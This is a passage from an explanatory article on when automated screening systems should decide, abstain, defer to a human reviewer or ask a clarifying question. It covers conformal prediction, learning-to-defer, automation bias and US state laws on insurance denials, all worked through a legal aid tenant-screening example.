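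Chow's rule is optimal if the probabilities are right. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, showed that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed separate cutoffs for each class. Suppose a model gives a group of tenants a 3% chance of qualifying when 15% of them do. The office denies them all at a real cost of 3 per tenant, three times the cost of a review. The error can't be found from the calculation, which starts from the 3%, so somebody has to check what happened to tenants who got that score.

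A worse failure occurs when a model makes a confident prediction about a case unlike anything in its training data. Rabanser and Papernot tested this with artificially corrupted photographs and with cancer images from a different hospital system. As the images became less like the training data, abstaining became less effective at separating easy cases from hard ones, and the systems made confident errors. A model trained only on cases with leases could give the tenant in the motel room a 2% chance of qualifying, and the office would then deny the case without a review.

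Engineers have long recognised this as a separate problem. Hu distinguishes an "ambiguity reject", for a case that lies between two classes, from a "distance reject", for a case that lies far from both. Chow's rule covers only ambiguity. To flag the motel tenant's case, the office also needs to check whether it resembles the cases the model learned from, and should do so before looking at the model's probability.

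The rule also assumes that reviews are correct and immediate. Muric and Minton state that they assume perfect reviewers and perfectly calibrated probabilities. If nobody reads the tenant's message before Friday, the case lapses, which has the same effect as a denial. If the chance of this is $q$, handing the case over costs $1 + 8q$, and accepting at 2.4 becomes the better choice once $q$ exceeds 17.5%. Reviewers' mistakes raise the cost similarly. So an office with a backlog may do better to accept a doubtful tenant than to queue the case.

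### Training a separate rejector

When a model's confidence is unreliable, one option is to stop using it to decide when to abstain. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, recounts an argument by Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri that confidence cutoffs are generally suboptimal unless the model is the best possible one. They proposed training two models together, a predictor that gives the answer and a rejector that decides whether to use it.

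Suppose a predictor relies mostly on income and assigns 90% confidence to its predictions for two groups of tenants. Its predictions are correct for 99% of the tenants who rent apartments and 60% of those who live in motels. Any cutoff on confidence accepts the predictions for both groups or withholds both. A rejector that takes the type of housing into account can accept the apartment predictions and withhold the motel ones. But it has to learn this from past motel cases, so it doesn't solve the problem of kinds of cases with no past examples.

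Training a rejector is awkward because the penalty to be minimised changes in jumps. The penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, a fixed amount $c$ for an abstention and 0 for a right answer, so a tiny change to the model usually leaves the penalty the same and gives the training process no direction. Researchers therefore minimise a smoother substitute, but a model could do well on the substitute and badly on the real penalty.

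Mao's thesis proves for several new substitutes that driving the substitute towards its minimum also drives the real cost towards its minimum, within the developer's chosen family of models. It also resolves two questions that earlier researchers had left open. Some of the results cover a predictor that is already trained, which suits an office that wants to add a rejector to an existing system. However, the guarantee doesn't ensure that the chosen family contains a good rejector, and it sets no limit on wrongful denials. Mao's abstention experiments used standard sets of small images, which are very different from tenants' messages.

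It is also unclear how much an office would gain from a rejector. Rabanser and Papernot cite a large comparison by Jaeger and colleagues in which the model's top probability was often hard to beat as a signal for abstaining. A plain cutoff on that probability is a reasonable place to start, and a rejector is worth adding if the office finds that errors cluster in a type of case the cutoff misses.

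### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction doesn't need calibrated probabilities. It uses past cases whose true answers are known to turn a model's output into a set of answers that remain possible. If the two answers are "qualifies" and "does not qualify", the set can contain either one, both or neither. When the set contains exactly one answer, the system gives that answer. Otherwise it abstains.

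Suppose the office has records of 99 tenants who qualified, and wants to keep "qualifies" in the set for at least 90% of such tenants in future. It ranks the probabilities of qualifying that the model gave those 99 from highest to lowest, and uses the 90th, say 12%, as a threshold. "Qualifies" then stays in the set for anyone to whom the model gives at least 12%. This works because a new qualifying tenant, if drawn from the same population, is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and 90 of those places are at or above the threshold.

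The office then does the same with past tenants who did not qualify. If "does not qualify" remains possible up to 55%, then both answers are possible for the tenant at 40%, and the case goes to a person. The office denies tenants below 12% and accepts those above 55%. If the model is poor, the guarantee still holds, but the two ranges overlap more and the office has more cases to review.

It is essential to draw the line separately for each group, as in this example. The standard method pools all past cases and promises 90% only on average, which it can achieve by doing well on the common group and badly on the rare one. Singh and colleagues measured the difference on 15 datasets, including loan defaults, hospital readmissions and equipment failures. With a target of 90%, the pooled method kept the true answer in the set for only 30.5% of the rare cases on average. For failures of a truck's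 air pressure system, where sound trucks outnumbered faulty ones by 58 to 1, it managed less than 1% with some models. Separate lines raised the average to 92.2%, and abstentions rose from 12.5% of cases to 38.3%. (Conformal papers call the share of sets that contain the true answer "coverage", which has nothing to do with the share of cases a system decides.)

Singh and colleagues treat an empty set as a sign that a case is atypical. With two answers and their scoring method, this sign is less useful because a set can be empty only if the model's probability that the applicant qualifies is in the middle, too low to include "qualifies" and too high to include "does not qualify". The motel tenant, at 2%, would get a set containing only "does not qualify" and be denied.

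The promise is an average over all qualifying tenants. Up to 10% of them may still be wrongly denied, and most of those could be people who write poor English or share some other trait. It also doesn't show what share of the tenants the office denies would have qualified. The promise no longer holds if new applicants differ from past ones, for instance after the eligibility rules change.

A stricter guarantee also requires more records. To limit wrongful denials to 1%, the office needs records of at least 99 past tenants who qualified. With fewer, the method can't rule out "qualifies" for anyone.

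Recent work tries to control errors and abstentions together. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) uses past cases to adjust two settings, which cases to decide and how many answers to keep, to meet a target for each. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) notes that earlier guarantees cover a single target that the user fixes in advance. An office that tries ten cutoffs on the same records and keeps the best-looking one therefore can't assume that such a guarantee still applies.

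All these methods require data on which past tenants qualified, including those the office turned away. Most offices have little data on that group, because they closed those files without finding out. If the records contain only tenants who passed the old screening, the 99 qualifying tenants in the example are those who were easy to recognise under that screening, and the line at 12% may be too high for other qualifying tenants.

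## Handing the case to a person

The cutoffs for abstaining are set as if the reviewer were always right. A system that uses them hands over the cases it is unsure about, even if the reviewer does worse on those cases than the system would. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a program that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer. The program is often wrong about melanomas without pigment, so it passes them to a doctor. If the doctor is wrong about them even more often, the program should give its own uncertain answer.

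### Training on the reviewer's errors

Madras and colleagues proposed learning to defer, which trains a program on the reviewer's errors as well as its own. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, as

$$L(h,r) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, l(x,y,h(x))\,\mathbb{1}_{r(x)=0} \;+\; l_{\text{exp}}(x,y,m)\,\mathbb{1}_{r(x)=1} \right]$$

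Here $x$ is the file, $y$ the right answer, $h(x)$ the program's answer and $m$ the reviewer's. $r(x)$ is 1 if the system hands the case over and 0 if it decides the case itself. Each $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise, so only one of the two terms counts in each case. The first term is the loss from the program's error when the system decides. The second is the loss from handing over, which covers the reviewer's errors and can include the reviewer's time. $\mathbb{E}$ averages over all cases.

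If handing over carries the same penalty for every case, this loss reduces to the one for plain abstaining. The two differ when the reviewer is better at some cases than others. If all errors are equally bad and reviews carry no penalty, the best rule is to hand over whenever the reviewer is at least as likely to be right as the program's best answer. A program with 95% confidence in its answer about a tenant with a lease should still hand the case over if the reviewer gets 99% of such cases right. It should keep a motel case on which it has only 60% confidence if the reviewer gets 55% of those right.

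A program can't easily learn from this loss directly, because the loss changes in jumps, like the penalty for a separate rejector. Mozannar and Sontag's substitute treats "hand over" as one more possible answer:

$$-\log s_y(x) \;-\; \mathbb{1}_{m=y}\,\log s_{\perp}(x)$$

The program divides 100% of its confidence among the possible answers and the option of handing the case over, giving $s_y(x)$ to the right answer and $s_{\perp}(x)$ to handing over. The first term of the training loss gets smaller as $s_y(x)$ rises. The second gets smaller as $s_{\perp}(x)$ rises, but it is included only for past cases that the reviewer got right. The program therefore learns to hand over the kinds of case that the reviewer usually gets right. For cases the reviewer got wrong, training only teaches it to find the answer itself.

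Mozannar and Sontag prove that minimising this substitute gives the best rule if the program can learn any pattern. Real programs can't, and Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) cite later work showing that minimising it may lead a restricted program to miss a perfect division of labour that it could have achieved. They propose substitutes without this flaw, including some for several reviewers.

Training the program together with the rule for handing cases to a reviewer matters most when the program is simple. In Mozannar and Sontag's illustration, the reviewer is perfect on the larger of two groups. A simple program trained on everyone fits neither group well. If training takes the reviewer into account, the program can leave the larger group to the reviewer and fit the smaller one well.

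Madras and colleagues argue that if a reviewer is biased against some group, a less biased program should hand over fewer of that group's cases. They tested this on simulated decision-makers because data on real ones were hard to get.

An office would have the same difficulty because it needs past cases with both the right answer and the reviewer's decision. With five reviewers, the standard method needs all five to judge every case. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that asks at most one expert about each training case, most often when the candidate rules for assigning cases disagree. It matched the standard method's accuracy with fewer than 40% of the expert queries. But the right answers still have to be known beforehand, and legal aid offices rarely know which of the people they turned away had qualified.

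### The tenant and a reviewer who makes mistakes

Suppose the reviewer wrongly denies a share $d$ of qualified tenants and wrongly accepts a share $a$ of unqualified ones. With the same illustrative costs as before, handing over a tenant whose chance of qualifying is $p$ costs

$$1 + 20\,p\,d + 4\,(1-p)\,a.$$

The tenant with the Friday deadline has $p = 0.4$. If the reviewer makes each kind of error 10% of the time, handing the case over has an expected loss of 1 + 0.80 + 0.24 = 2.04. Accepting the tenant without a review has an expected loss of 2.40, so the office should hand the case over. If the other error rate stays at 10%, accepting becomes better once the reviewer wrongly denies more than 14.5% of qualified tenants. At 15%, for example, handing over has an expected loss of 2.44.

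Under the rule that compares only the chances of being right, the program would hand the case to a person in both situations. Even the less careful reviewer is right about 88% of tenants like this one, compared with 60% for the program's best guess. But that rule leaves out the cost of the review.

Reviewer errors also narrow the range of cases worth handing over. With a perfect reviewer, the range covers cases with a 5% to 75% chance of qualifying, but it narrows to about 8% to 46% if the reviewer makes each kind of error 10% of the time.

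These error rates assume that the reviewer can get information the program didn't have. If the 40% already reflects everything in the tenant's message, a person who reads only that message can't do better than accept every such tenant. The expected loss is then 2.40 from errors plus 1 for the review, which is worse than accepting at once. The review is worthwhile if the reviewer can phone the tenant or look up the landlord's lawsuit. Mozannar and Sontag allow for this by giving the expert access to information that the program lacks.

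*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses the expert and the extra information together. Suppose a lawyer's review of the tenant's case costs 1.50 and expected errors add 0.40, for a total of 1.90, compared with 2.04 for the intake worker. If a court search costing 0.30 reduces the intake worker's expected errors from 1.04 to 0.40, the intake worker's total falls to 1.70. If the search adds nothing for the lawyer, who already knows about the lawsuit, the best choice is the intake worker with the search. A system that chose the reviewer before considering the search could pick the lawyer instead.

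### More cases than reviewers can read

An office with few reviewers may be unable to review every case that merits it. It should then rank cases by how much a review would reduce the expected cost of errors. The table ranks four tenants' cases this way, assuming a reviewer who makes each type of error 10% of the time.

| Chance of qualifying | Best decision without a review | Cost of that decision | Cost of the reviewer's errors | Reduction from a review |
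|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Deny | 2.00 | 0.56 | 1.44 |
| 15% | Deny | 3.00 | 0.64 | 2.36 |
| 40% | Accept | 2.40 | 1.04 | 1.36 |
| 70% | Accept | 1.20 | 1.52 | −0.32 |

If staff have time for two reviews, those reviews should go to the tenants at 15% and 10%. The tenant with the Friday deadline narrowly misses a review and is accepted without one. Reviewing the tenant at 70% would make things worse even if it took no staff time, because the reviewer's wrongful denials would do more harm than the occasional wrongful acceptance.

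Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove a general version of this ranking. Each person or program can take a fixed share of the cases, and the best policy assigns each case to whichever has the highest

$$\mu_a(x) - \lambda_a,$$

where $\mu_a(x)$ is the chance that decision-maker $a$ gets case $x$ right and $\lambda_a$ is the "shadow price" of that decision-maker's time. A busy reviewer has a high price and gets only the cases where they add the most. In the table, any price between 1.36 and 1.44 for a review would fill exactly two slots.

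So someone with a worse overall record can still be the right choice for some cases. Wu and colleagues show this with two language models. One answered 47% of a set of exam questions correctly and the other 32%, but the second did better on college chemistry.

A fixed share does not adjust to how many people are waiting. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does. It hands a case over only if the expected harm from the program's error outweighs the work of the review plus the extra waiting that the case will cause. The cutoff therefore changes with the backlog, and the same message might go to a person on a quiet day but not on a busy one.

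By their formulas, the added waiting cost for a simple queue with no new arrivals is $w(b+1)/\mu$, where $b$ is the number of cases already waiting, $w$ is the cost of one case waiting for one hour, and $\mu$ is the chance that staff finish a case in any given hour. Suppose $w$ is 0.05 and staff finish a case every two hours on average. With two cases ahead of the tenant, waiting adds 0.30 and the total cost of handing over is 2.34, still less than the cost of accepting. With three ahead, the total is 2.44, which is more than the cost of accepting, so the office should accept the tenant without a review. New arrivals would raise the added cost because they would have to wait longer too.

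A fixed penalty for each hour of waiting understates the harm of delay to someone with a deadline. With a perfect reviewer, handing over the case is worthwhile if the tenant's case has less than a 17.5% chance of lapsing on Friday. With a reviewer who makes each type of error 10% of the time, that limit drops to about 5%.

The system gets feedback on the program's accuracy only when a person checks a case. If the program happens to do well on its first few cases of some type, the system may stop sending that type to reviewers, and the program's frequent errors on it may go undetected. Saketos and colleagues' algorithm therefore assumes that accuracy is low until enough reviews show otherwise. They tested it on maths and medical exam questions, with experts who were always right.

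Reviewers also get tired. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) describes a system that accounts for changes in a reviewer's accuracy as they handle more cases, and sets a minimum and maximum workload. The tenant loses the whole benefit of a review if fatigue raises the reviewer's wrongful denials from 10% to 15%.

### Whether reviewers correct the machine or follow it

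A reviewer who sees the program's recommendation may simply adopt it, a tendency researchers call automation bias. The opposite tendency, ignoring good advice from a machine, is called algorithm aversion.

Some of the best evidence from real work comes from a software fault at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide which calls to investigate. From August 2016, a program showed them a risk score from 1 to 20. It also labeled some high-risk calls "mandatory", which meant workers needed a supervisor's approval to leave them uninvestigated. The county later discovered that some scores had been wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the scores workers saw with the ones they should have seen, using data on 11,802 calls.

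The workers often noticed when a score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. They seem to have chosen well, since social workers later opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low, and for 15% of the others.

They were worse at catching scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all calls with the "mandatory" label, and still investigated 57% of those that were given it by mistake. For most other scores that were too high, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no such clear pattern.

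The study suggests several reasons why the workers did as well as they did. They had information from the call itself and could look up the family's records, where the correct information was still available. They had also learned to make these decisions without a score, so staff who started after the program was introduced might do worse. The study used existing records and couldn't test these explanations. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, so it provides less evidence about large errors.

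The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions came from the researchers, and a real system might be wrong less often or in more obvious ways. But the result suggests that expertise alone is not enough to protect against bad advice.

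Other experiments found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made 560 assessments with AI advice and changed their answers because of it in 67. The advice corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38. Under time pressure, these harmful changes were no more frequent, but the resulting errors were larger.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that 9.0% of a general-public sample followed incorrect AI advice, compared with 3.9% of US military cadets at West Point. The cadets were apparently no more willing than the public to follow correct advice, so resisting bad advice and using good advice may be separate skills.

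The type of task probably explains some of this variation. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine gave paid online participants tasks in which they had no stake. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker when experts did tasks resembling their own jobs. The mammogram experiment does not fit this pattern, since radiologists read mammograms for a living.

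The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion if correcting it took extra work. A screening program would have the same problem if it let staff confirm a denial with one click but required a written explanation to overturn it.

One randomized trial found no sign that doctors copied a chatbot's assessments. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a chatbot assessed patients before they saw a specialist. The notes of doctors who received its assessments were practically indistinguishable from those of doctors who did not. This is reassuring about routine use, but it doesn't show what the doctors would do with a wrong assessment.

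Even a modest effect would matter for the legal aid office. If seeing "probably does not qualify" makes the reviewer wrongly deny 15% of qualified tenants instead of 10%, the office would do better to accept these cases without review. The Allegheny workers could check the program against the call and the records, but legal aid reviewers can't make a similar check if the office gives them only the program's summary of a tenant's message.

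### Laws that require a person to deny

Several US states now regulate how health insurers use software to decide whether a treatment is medically necessary. Many of these laws let software help with the review but require a person to make or approve a denial.

California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, is an early and influential example of a law requiring human review. Since January 1, 2025, it has prohibited denials based solely on an algorithm, according to OPEN MINDS's *California Requires AI-Assisted Medical Necessity Decisions To Be Supervised*. A licensed professional must make an individual determination for each patient, and software may not deny or delay care, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2024). That restriction seems to leave room for automatic approvals, but Tobey, Birrane and Kopans (2024), in *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health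 Insurers*, read the law as barring AI tools from making any decisions about medical necessity.

Other states followed. Four passed laws against AI denials in 2025, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). Arizona's requires a health care provider to review a request independently before the insurer denies it. Becker's, in *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026*, lists seven more, which differ in what they ask of the person:

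- Iowa's law took effect in July 2026. Insurers may use AI for the first review of a request, but not as the sole basis for denying, delaying or downgrading it.
- Washington's law took effect on June 11, 2026. Only licensed professionals may deny a request as medically unnecessary, and they must evaluate the patient's clinical history, according to PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions*.
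- Georgia's law takes effect in January 2027. A licensed provider must review and approve every denial. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* adds that no coverage decision may rest on software alone, which would appear to rule out fully automatic approvals as well.

These laws don't cover everyone with private insurance. Many large employers pay their workers' medical claims themselves, and a federal law, ERISA, usually exempts these plans from state insurance rules, as Becker's *Federal vs. state AI rules* explains. The state laws may also lose force. PYMNTS reports that a December 2025 executive order seeks to override most state regulation of AI. The White House has since recommended that Congress do so by statute, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026).

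One reason to treat approvals and denials differently is that a wrongful approval wastes money, while a wrongful denial can leave a patient untreated. Reviewing approvals also doesn't find more people who qualify, since the people approved would get help anyway. In simulations by Muric and Minton, sending more low-scoring cases to reviewers increased the number of qualifying cases found, while moving the cutoff for automatic acceptance made little difference.

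Supporters also argue that software misses too much about the patient. Senator Becker's office, which promoted the California bill, says on its website that no algorithm has a complete picture of a patient's history or of the care they need. Insurers also have a financial reason to deny coverage. In *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* (2026), Monahan reviews a law article in which Jennifer Oliva describes coverage algorithms trained on data optimised for containing costs.

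Whether such a rule is worthwhile depends on how bad a wrongful denial is. In the earlier example of 1,000 tenants, the system denied 847, of whom 36 qualified. Suppose a law required a person to review all 847, and the reviewer made each kind of error 10% of the time. The reviews would rescue about 32 qualified tenants and wrongly accept about 81 others. Reviewers' time and the wrongful acceptances would cost about 1,170 in total, so the rule is worthwhile only if each wrongful denial costs more than about 36. The legal aid office put that cost at 20, which is too low to justify the rule. For an insurer deciding on cancer treatment, a wrongful denial might cost far more than 36.

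That calculation assumes that the reviewers read the files. Reviewing 847 files takes about 141 hours at ten minutes each, but only about seven hours at thirty seconds each, and a reviewer who signs every denial overturns none of the wrong ones. This is a realistic worry. KFF Health News cites reporting by ProPublica and others that insurers used algorithms to deny claims rapidly, "apparently with little review by a doctor". Cigna's chief executive told Congress that AI is "never used for a denial". Both statements could be true if software picks out the claims and a doctor signs the denials in bulk.

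A law that only forbids AI as the "sole basis" for a denial is easy to satisfy with a quick signature. Washington's requirement to evaluate the patient's history is harder to satisfy that way, though a regulator would still have to find out whether the evaluation took place. According to Skeete's *Doctors Not AI Act of 2026*, a federal bill, H.R. 10210, would also forbid reviewers to presume that the AI is right.

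Becker's reports that Utah's new law makes insurers publish their approval and denial statistics. A regulator can't tell from those figures whether a reviewer who agrees with the software checked the case carefully or never opened the file. The regulator could find out by adding unmarked test cases that the software wrongly recommends denying, and counting how many of those recommendations the reviewers overturn.

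## Asking: when a question is worth its cost

A review of the tenant's case costs 1, most of it staff time. A text message with one question costs much less, and the reply might settle the case. Whether the office should send it depends on the value of information, which is how much the answer would lower the expected cost of the decision. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, take this idea from a 1961 book by Raiffa and Schlaifer and use it to decide when a language model should question its user. In terms of costs, the value of a question $q$ is

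$$\text{VoI}(q) = C(p) - \sum_y P(y)\,C(p_y).$$

Here $C(p)$ is the expected cost of the best decision when the tenant's chance of qualifying is $p$, $P(y)$ is the chance of getting answer $y$, and $p_y$ is the tenant's chance of qualifying after that answer. The office should ask only if this value is greater than the cost of asking.

A question has no value if every answer leads to the same decision, even if the office learns something about the tenant. Suppose the office asks whether the landlord is a company, and 60% of qualified tenants and 50% of unqualified ones say yes. A yes raises this tenant's chance of qualifying from 40% to 44%, and a no lowers it to 35%. Both are between the cutoffs of 5% and 75%, so the office hands the case over either way.

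An answer that costs nothing can't make the expected result worse if the office interprets it correctly and then picks the best decision, because the office could always ignore it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) includes a proof of this. Even an answer that settled the case with certainty would save only the 1 that the office now spends on a review, so no question about this tenant is worth more than 1.

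### Asking the tenant about court papers

Suppose the office asks "Have you received court papers?", and 90% of qualified tenants and 10% of unqualified ones would answer yes. Of every 100 tenants like this one, 40 qualify, so 36 qualified and 6 unqualified tenants would answer yes.

| Answer | Tenants per 100 | Chance of qualifying | Best decision | Cost per tenant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 42 | 0.86 | Accept | 0.57 |
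| No | 58 | 0.07 | Hand over | 1.00 |

The average cost after asking is 0.82, compared with 1 for handing the case over at once, so the question is worth 0.18. If asking costs 0.1, the total is 0.92, which is still slightly lower than 1. The office doesn't deny tenants who answer no, because 7% of them qualify and a denial would cost 1.38 on average, more than handing the case over.

The 0.1 combines several costs. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies AI agents that share one busy supervisor, and separately counts the interruption a question causes, the time needed to answer it and the delay to the task. For a tenant with a Friday deadline, the delay could easily be the largest cost.

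Asking reduces the average cost by more if reviewers make mistakes. With a reviewer who makes each kind of error 10% of the time, sending this tenant's case straight to review costs 2.04, and asking first costs 1.14. But after a "no", a review would cost 1.51 and a denial 1.38, so the office would deny those tenants without the human review they would have had if it hadn't asked.

Sometimes it is better to act first and correct mistakes later. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' program takes into account that a user can correct it after it acts, and it asks fewer questions when corrections take little effort. Wrongly accepting a tenant for an intake interview is easy to correct, because the interviewer will soon find out whether the tenant qualifies. If a wrongful acceptance counts as a loss of 1 instead of 4, accepting is the best decision whether the answer is yes or no, so the question is not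 worth asking. A denial is harder to correct, because a tenant who has been turned away may not come back before Friday.

### The two thresholds for a medical test

Doctors face the same choice when they can treat a patient, withhold treatment or order a test first. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) showed that the test is useful only when the probability of disease lies between two thresholds. Below the lower one, the testing threshold, the doctor should withhold treatment without testing, because even a positive result would leave the disease too unlikely to treat. Above the higher one, the test-treatment threshold, the doctor should treat without testing, because even after a negative result the disease would be too likely to go untreated.

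de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, give formulas for both. Let $H$ be the harm of treating a patient who doesn't have the disease, and $B$ the benefit of treating one who does. $Se$ is the share of patients with the disease who test positive, and $Sp$ the share of those without it who test negative. Then

$$p_{\text{testing}} = \frac{(1-Sp)H}{(1-Sp)H + Se\,B}, \qquad p_{\text{test-treatment}} = \frac{Sp\,H}{Sp\,H + (1-Se)B}.$$

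A legal aid office without reviewers can use the same formulas, with accepting in place of treating. $H$ is then 4, $B$ is 20, and the question about court papers has an $Se$ and an $Sp$ of 0.9. The thresholds are 2.2% and 64%. These formulas leave out any loss from asking itself, and including a loss of 0.1 narrows the range slightly, to between 2.7% and 62.5%. The tenant, at 40%, is well inside that range. Asking has an expected loss of 1.14, compared with 2.40 for accepting without a question.

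An office that has reviewers can gain from asking tenants it would otherwise accept. For a tenant with an 80% chance of qualifying, accepting at once has an expected loss of 0.80, while asking first and reviewing the case only if the tenant says no lowers it to 0.44.

The thresholds depend heavily on how much harm a missed case does. De Rooij and colleagues describe a study that inferred thresholds from clinicians' decisions about invented patients who had HIV and might have tuberculosis. For stable outpatients with possible tuberculosis of the lungs, a common rapid test was useful when the probability of tuberculosis was between 6.2% and 96%. For unstable ones, the range was 0.92% to 77%. A tenant facing eviction on Friday resembles the unstable patient, so the office should be slower to deny without asking and quicker to accept without asking.

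Doctors don't necessarily use the thresholds these calculations produce. For one form of tuberculosis, the treatment threshold calculated from costs and benefits is a probability of 2% to 3%, but most physicians said they would want at least 20% to 50%. De Rooij and colleagues suggest that doctors may feel worse about harm from a treatment they gave than from one they withheld. Screening staff might have the opposite bias if managers notice wrongful acceptances and never hear about wrongful denials. That is a good reason to write down how much harm each kind of error causes before choosing the questions.

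The two-threshold rule also assumes that a test has only two possible results. Mungan shows in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that this makes the rule recommend too little testing when results vary by degree, as tenants' replies often do. "Yes, the hearing is on Thursday" is stronger evidence than "I think so", and an office that records both as "yes" will underestimate the value of asking.

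### When the tenant does not reply

So far every tenant has answered. Now suppose that 20% never reply, and that the other 80% answer as before. The cost of asking then depends on what the office does with the silent tenants. If $s$ is the share who don't reply and $D$ is the cost of the decision the office makes about them, the total is

$$0.82\,(1-s) + D\,s + 0.1.$$

| Decision about silent tenants | Cost of that decision ($D$) | Total cost if 20% are silent | Silent share above which asking loses |
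|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over to a person | 1.00 | 0.96 | 44% |
| Accept | 2.40 | 1.24 | 5.1% |
| Deny | 8.00 | 2.36 | 1.1% |

Handing every case to a person without asking costs 1. If cases go to a person when the tenant doesn't reply, asking still costs less, though by a smaller margin than before. If those cases are denied instead, as happens in some benefit programs, asking costs more than twice as much as not asking, and it becomes the worse choice once about 1.1% of tenants fail to reply. The question, the tenants and their answers are the same in both cases. An office that denies tenants who don't reply would therefore need replies from almost everyone to make this question worth sending, and a message to someone in the middle of an eviction is unlikely to get that many.

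The table assumes that silence is unrelated to eligibility, so 40% of silent tenants qualify, as in the whole group. The true share could be higher or lower. It may be higher because tenants who are about to lose their homes may have had their phones cut off. If 12 of the 20 silent tenants in every hundred qualify, the total cost when silent tenants are denied rises from 2.36 to 3.20. Even if every silent tenant gets a review, the total is about 1.00, no better than handing everyone over immediately, because fewer of the tenants who would have answered yes reply.

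Silent tenants may instead be people who have solved their problem or realised that they don't qualify. Denying them is better than a review only if fewer than 5% of them qualify, the same cutoff as for any other tenant. If 20 in every hundred tenants are silent, this means that fewer than one of the 40 qualified tenants could be silent, compared with nearly a third of the unqualified ones. As with blank boxes on a form, the office can find out how many qualify only by contacting some of these tenants.

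Waiting for a reply also uses time that a reviewer needs. If 20% of tenants don't reply, the advantage of asking is only 0.044 per tenant. It disappears if waiting raises each silent tenant's chance of missing the Friday deadline by more than about 3 percentage points. The office can avoid most of this risk by putting the case in the reviewer's queue when it sends the question. If a yes arrives before the reviewer gets to the case, the office accepts the tenant and removes the case from the queue. Similarly, Wang and colleagues' agents keep searching for a missing fact after asking their supervisor about it, and withdraw the question if they find the answer first.

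### The most informative question and the most useful one

Many programs choose the question that most reduces uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which for a tenant with chance $p$ of qualifying is

$$-p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

It is 1 bit when $p$ is 50% and zero when the answer is certain. The expected fall in entropy is called information gain.

Suppose the office can ask about either court papers or household income, and nobody over its income limit qualifies. Suppose also that half of the unqualified tenants have incomes over the limit, and that everyone reports their income correctly.

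| | Court papers | Household income |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.51 bits | 0.28 bits |
| Best guess is right afterwards | 90% | 70% |
| Reviews avoided per 100 tenants | 42 | 30 |
| Cost of resulting errors per 100 tenants | 24 | 0 |
| Value of the question per tenant | 0.18 | 0.30 |

The income question is worth more than the question about court papers, even though the court papers question reduces uncertainty more and produces more correct guesses. Asking about income lets the office safely deny 30 tenants and send the rest to review. Asking about court papers avoids more reviews, but the office then accepts six unqualified tenants, and those mistakes cancel more than half of the savings.

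*Information search with situation-specific reward functions* (Meder and Nelson, 2012) used a computer to search for cases where this conflict is extreme. In one of them, 36% of items belong to category X and the rest to category Y, and a person can look at one of two features before guessing. Looking at the first feature raises the share of correct guesses from 64% to 82%, while looking at the second barely changes it. But when the reward for correctly guessing X is ten times the reward for correctly guessing Y, the first feature is almost worthless, because even after it gives evidence against X, guessing X is about as good as guessing Y. The second feature is worth about 35 times as much because one of its values rules out X.

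In experiments with invented plankton, people who had learned to sort items by their true category mostly looked at the feature that was best for accuracy, even when the other feature would have earned them more. People who had learned with unequal payoffs chose the more profitable feature, but they tended to stay with it when the payoffs became equal, although it was then worse for both accuracy and earnings. An office that adopts another program's questions could make the same mistake, since those questions may suit a program with different payoffs.

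The distinction also matters for language models. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared two versions of their program on ambiguous questions, with a language model playing the user. With a small Llama model, the version that maximised information gain asked up to nine questions per conversation. The version that used the value of information asked fewer than six and reached slightly better answers, so its main benefit was that users had less to answer.

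### When to stop asking

Dong and colleagues' program stops when no remaining question is worth more than it costs. This rule is sensible, but the program evaluates only one question ahead, and a question may be worthwhile only because of the follow-up it makes possible.

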